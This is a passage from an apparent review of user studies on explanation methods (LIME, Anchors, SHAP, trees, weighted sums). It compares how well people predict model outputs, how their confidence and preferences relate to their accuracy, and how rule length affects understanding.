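| **Re-arrest (two)** | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
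| **First image** | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| **Second image** | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students using anchors were right on at least 87% of the cases they answered in every task, but they always answered fewer cases than students using LIME. After one explanation on the income data, students using LIME were right on about 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while students using anchors were right on 43% and never wrong. On the re-arrest data, one LIME explanation was clearly more useful than one anchor, because students answered more than twice as many cases with about the same precision.

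Which method did better overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, each method does better in three of the six rows. If a wrong answer loses three points, Anchors does better in four.

In every row, students also took less time per prediction with anchors. Checking whether a case meets a few conditions is quicker than adding up weights. Part of the difference may come from "I don't know" answers, which anchor users gave more often and which probably take less thought.

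The percentages are imprecise because the sample is small. They are consistent with 13 students making ten predictions per table, so the 100% comes from about 56 answers. After the second explanation, precision with LIME rose from 68.3% to 89.9% on the income data but fell from 98.1% to 72.9% on the re-arrest data. Such large changes suggest that the results depend heavily on which explanations and test cases the students saw.

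Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that students knew to decline when an anchor didn't apply. But in their tests with simulated users, an average anchor applied to at most 11% of income cases and 7% of re-arrest cases. After seeing one anchor, students answered 43% of the income cases and 25% of the re-arrest cases. Unless the anchors in the study were unusually broad, students must have based many of these answers on the earlier predictions or on common sense about income and crime.

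The participants' training limits how far the results apply to other people, such as loan applicants or doctors. The researchers also tested their own new method, although they had created LIME too.

### When everyone has to answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods on neural networks that classified film reviews and predicted income. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they had to give an answer for every case. After exclusions, the study had 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions.

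In the forward test, participants studied 16 predictions without explanations and predicted the network's output on new inputs. Then they studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and repeated the test on the same new inputs. They couldn't look back at the examples while answering. Comparing each person's two rounds shows how much they improved after seeing the explanations.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the network's prediction, then predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one.

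Hase and Bansal also made sure that the network was wrong on half of the inputs. The income network was right on 83.5% of ordinary test cases, so someone who knew the true answers could predict its output that often without understanding it. On the balanced inputs, they would succeed only 50% of the time. Balancing makes the test fairer, but it also makes the network's errors about three times as common as in ordinary use.

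The table shows the change in accuracy after people saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two rows combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Results grouped by | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| **Income data** | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| **Forward tests** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
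| **Counterfactual tests** | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

The only statistically significant gain in the table is LIME's on the income data (p = 0.014). This doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchors, because their gains differ by about 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12. The study also made ten comparisons across methods and datasets. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value this low.

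One of the other methods, which explains a prediction by showing a similar training example, improved accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. A combination of LIME, Anchors and two other methods had no clear benefit.

Anchors did worse here than in the 2018 study, probably in part because people had to guess whenever an anchor didn't apply. If the students in the 2018 study had guessed on every table case they skipped and got half of them right, LIME would have been more accurate in two of the four table rounds (77% to 62% and 81% to 73%) and Anchors in the other two (72% to 66% and 71% to 64%).

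In the counterfactual test, for example, the network rated a film review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review used "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied. LIME misleadingly gave every word a tiny weight, which suggested that the edits wouldn't matter, but the prediction changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after people saw explanations from the different methods.

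The studies also differed in other ways. Besides LIME's weights, Hase and Bansal showed its starting value, the sum of the weights and its predicted output, which may have made LIME easier to use. Their participants also had to remember 16 explanations instead of one or two, and some found this difficult. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a program that simulated a user also predicted the network better with LIME than with Anchors.

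LIME can also make people worse at predicting a model. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested 36 students with a background in computer science. Each student saw explanations from one method and took a similar forward test, again without an "I don't know" option.

| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after explanations | p-value |
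|---|---|---|---|
| **LIME** | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 |
| **Anchors** | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
| **SHAP** | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 |

One possible reason is that LIME highlighted the wrong words. In a separate test, the researchers mixed sentences written by people and by ChatGPT into single documents. They checked whether the highest-scoring word came from the kind of text the detector had predicted. It did in 54.6% of LIME's explanations, compared with 56.5% for random scores and 69.2% for SHAP. Students who learned from LIME's highlighted words may therefore have learned cues that the detectors didn't use.

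The anchors in this study were also weaker than usual, because the search was so slow that Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the precision target from 95% to 75% and limited the number of samples. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much anchors with the usual target would help.

### Reading an explanation and remembering it

A larger experiment suggests that people use rules well when they can see them but have trouble remembering them. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained one neural network to predict wine quality and another to predict whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. They recruited 340 people online and explained the networks to one group with decision trees that imitated the whole network, to another with weighted sums that did the same, and to a third with a mixture of both.

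Participants made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation visible and some without, and learned the network's actual prediction after each one. The researchers chose cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who always followed the explanation would score about 90%.

With the tree visible, participants were right on 74.8% of wine cases and 78.7% of mushroom cases. Without it, they were right on 63.9% of both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. As a result, each form of explanation won one comparison:

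- On the mushroom data, with the explanation visible, people did better with the tree (78.7%) than with the weights (65.6%).
- On the wine data, with the explanation hidden, people did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%).

Interviews with 24 students in an earlier part of the study help explain this. To use a tree from memory, a person has to recall which feature comes first, its threshold and where each branch leads. One student used a threshold of 0.56 when the right one was 0.72. Students given weights often ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which features counted for or against a label.

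Bin Rawshan and colleagues give two possible reasons for the tree's success on mushrooms. The relationships in that data are less linear, which makes them harder to represent with weights, and the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

Participants then tried to change the network's prediction by changing one feature. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. The success rates did not differ significantly on the mushroom data.

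The exact thresholds in a tree may have caused some of the failures. Suppose the tree separates good wine from bad at 11% alcohol, but the network's prediction for a particular wine changes only at 11.8%. Raising the alcohol from 10.8% to 11.1% would then change the tree's prediction but not the network's. People with trees did make smaller changes than people with weights. The researchers' model of human reasoning also suggests that people with trees often just repeated a change they had made before.

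The results apply only to people who understood the explanations reasonably well, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. The study also compares a tree with a weighted sum as explanations of a whole network, so it can't show whether an anchor or a LIME explanation is better for a single prediction.

### Predictions about photographs

There is much less evidence on photographs. In the 2018 study's image tasks, both methods identified which words in the question mattered, not which parts of the picture.

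In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) ran a pilot study with photographs of seven everyday objects. They showed 20 people only the parts of the photographs that LIME or a person had chosen as supporting a label. The 15 who returned the questionnaire identified the object 75.6% of the time when the explained label was correct and 18.5% of the time when it was wrong.

The researchers call these cut-outs "anchors", but they aren't rules and have no measured precision. The task was to recognise an object from part of its photograph, so the results don't show whether people could predict the network's output on a new photograph.

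When people in the pilot marked the important parts themselves, they often circled overlapping regions and said that the combination or arrangement mattered. Cut-outs can't express this, but a rule can at least require several parts to be present together.

None of these experiments tested neuron rules. To test them, researchers would have to describe each condition in words or pictures. If people then made mistakes, it would be hard to tell whether the rule or its description caused them.

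### Confidence, ratings and preferences

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. On the first image in the 2018 study, students answered 39.8% of the questions before seeing any explanation and 71.5% after seeing LIME's, but their precision (the share of their answers that were correct) fell from 61.5% to 57.5%. With anchors, they answered slightly fewer questions than with no explanation, and their precision rose to 93.0%.

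In that study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors made them more precise. The other two thought they were more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. Several students said that applying anchors was easier than combining LIME's weights.

Participants in other studies preferred LIME. Hase and Bansal had people rate explanations from 1 to 7, and LIME averaged 5.4 on the income data and 4.8 on film reviews, compared with 5.0 and 3.9 for Anchors. But people who rated an explanation higher were not clearly more likely to predict the network correctly. For film reviews, the estimated effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 on the chance of a correct prediction was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

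The contrast was sharper in the study of text detectors. Students rated how well each method helped them understand why the detector made its decision, giving LIME 3.6, SHAP 3.1 and Anchors 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Yet LIME was the only method that significantly lowered their accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that some students may have rated how well they understood the difference between human and machine writing instead of the detector.

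*Features of Explainability* (2022) found a similar gap between opinion and performance with other types of explanation. Its 127 participants predicted a simple system equally well whether they were told what caused a decision or what would have changed it, but they were more satisfied with the second type of explanation and trusted it more. Trust is also a poor guide to whether a rule is useful, since misleading rules made people more willing to trust a biased bail model.

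Participants' comments should not count as evidence of understanding. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, and 8 said feature-based explanations were helpful. These comments don't show which kind of explanation would help people predict the model.

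### How long a rule can be

There is little direct evidence on how rule length affects understanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared trees with at most two tests per path against trees with at most three, and weighted sums with three features against sums with six. They found that the added complexity had no significant effect on accuracy.

Both trees were short, so length could still matter. People who can see the tree make only one more comparison with three levels than with two, although those working from memory have to remember seven tests instead of three if the tree is full. By comparison, the neuron rules for handwritten digits had 7 to 15 conditions, and some ensembles had hundreds.

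Much longer rules could cause more errors because each condition is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose someone checks each condition correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. They would check every condition correctly 94% of the time for a rule with three conditions, but only 74% of the time for one with 15. Some mistakes wouldn't change the final answer, so they would get the answer wrong less often than these figures suggest.

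*Features of Explainability* found that people understood explanations more easily when the explanations used categories instead of continuous numbers. "Married" may therefore be easier to use than "credit score between 649 and 699", even though each counts as one condition in a rule.

Length also matters for scores. To predict an output from feature weights, a person may have to multiply each weight by the feature's value and add the results. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that explanations with few non-zero scores worked best for forward predictions under time pressure. Without time pressure, they did no better than explanations chosen to match the model closely.
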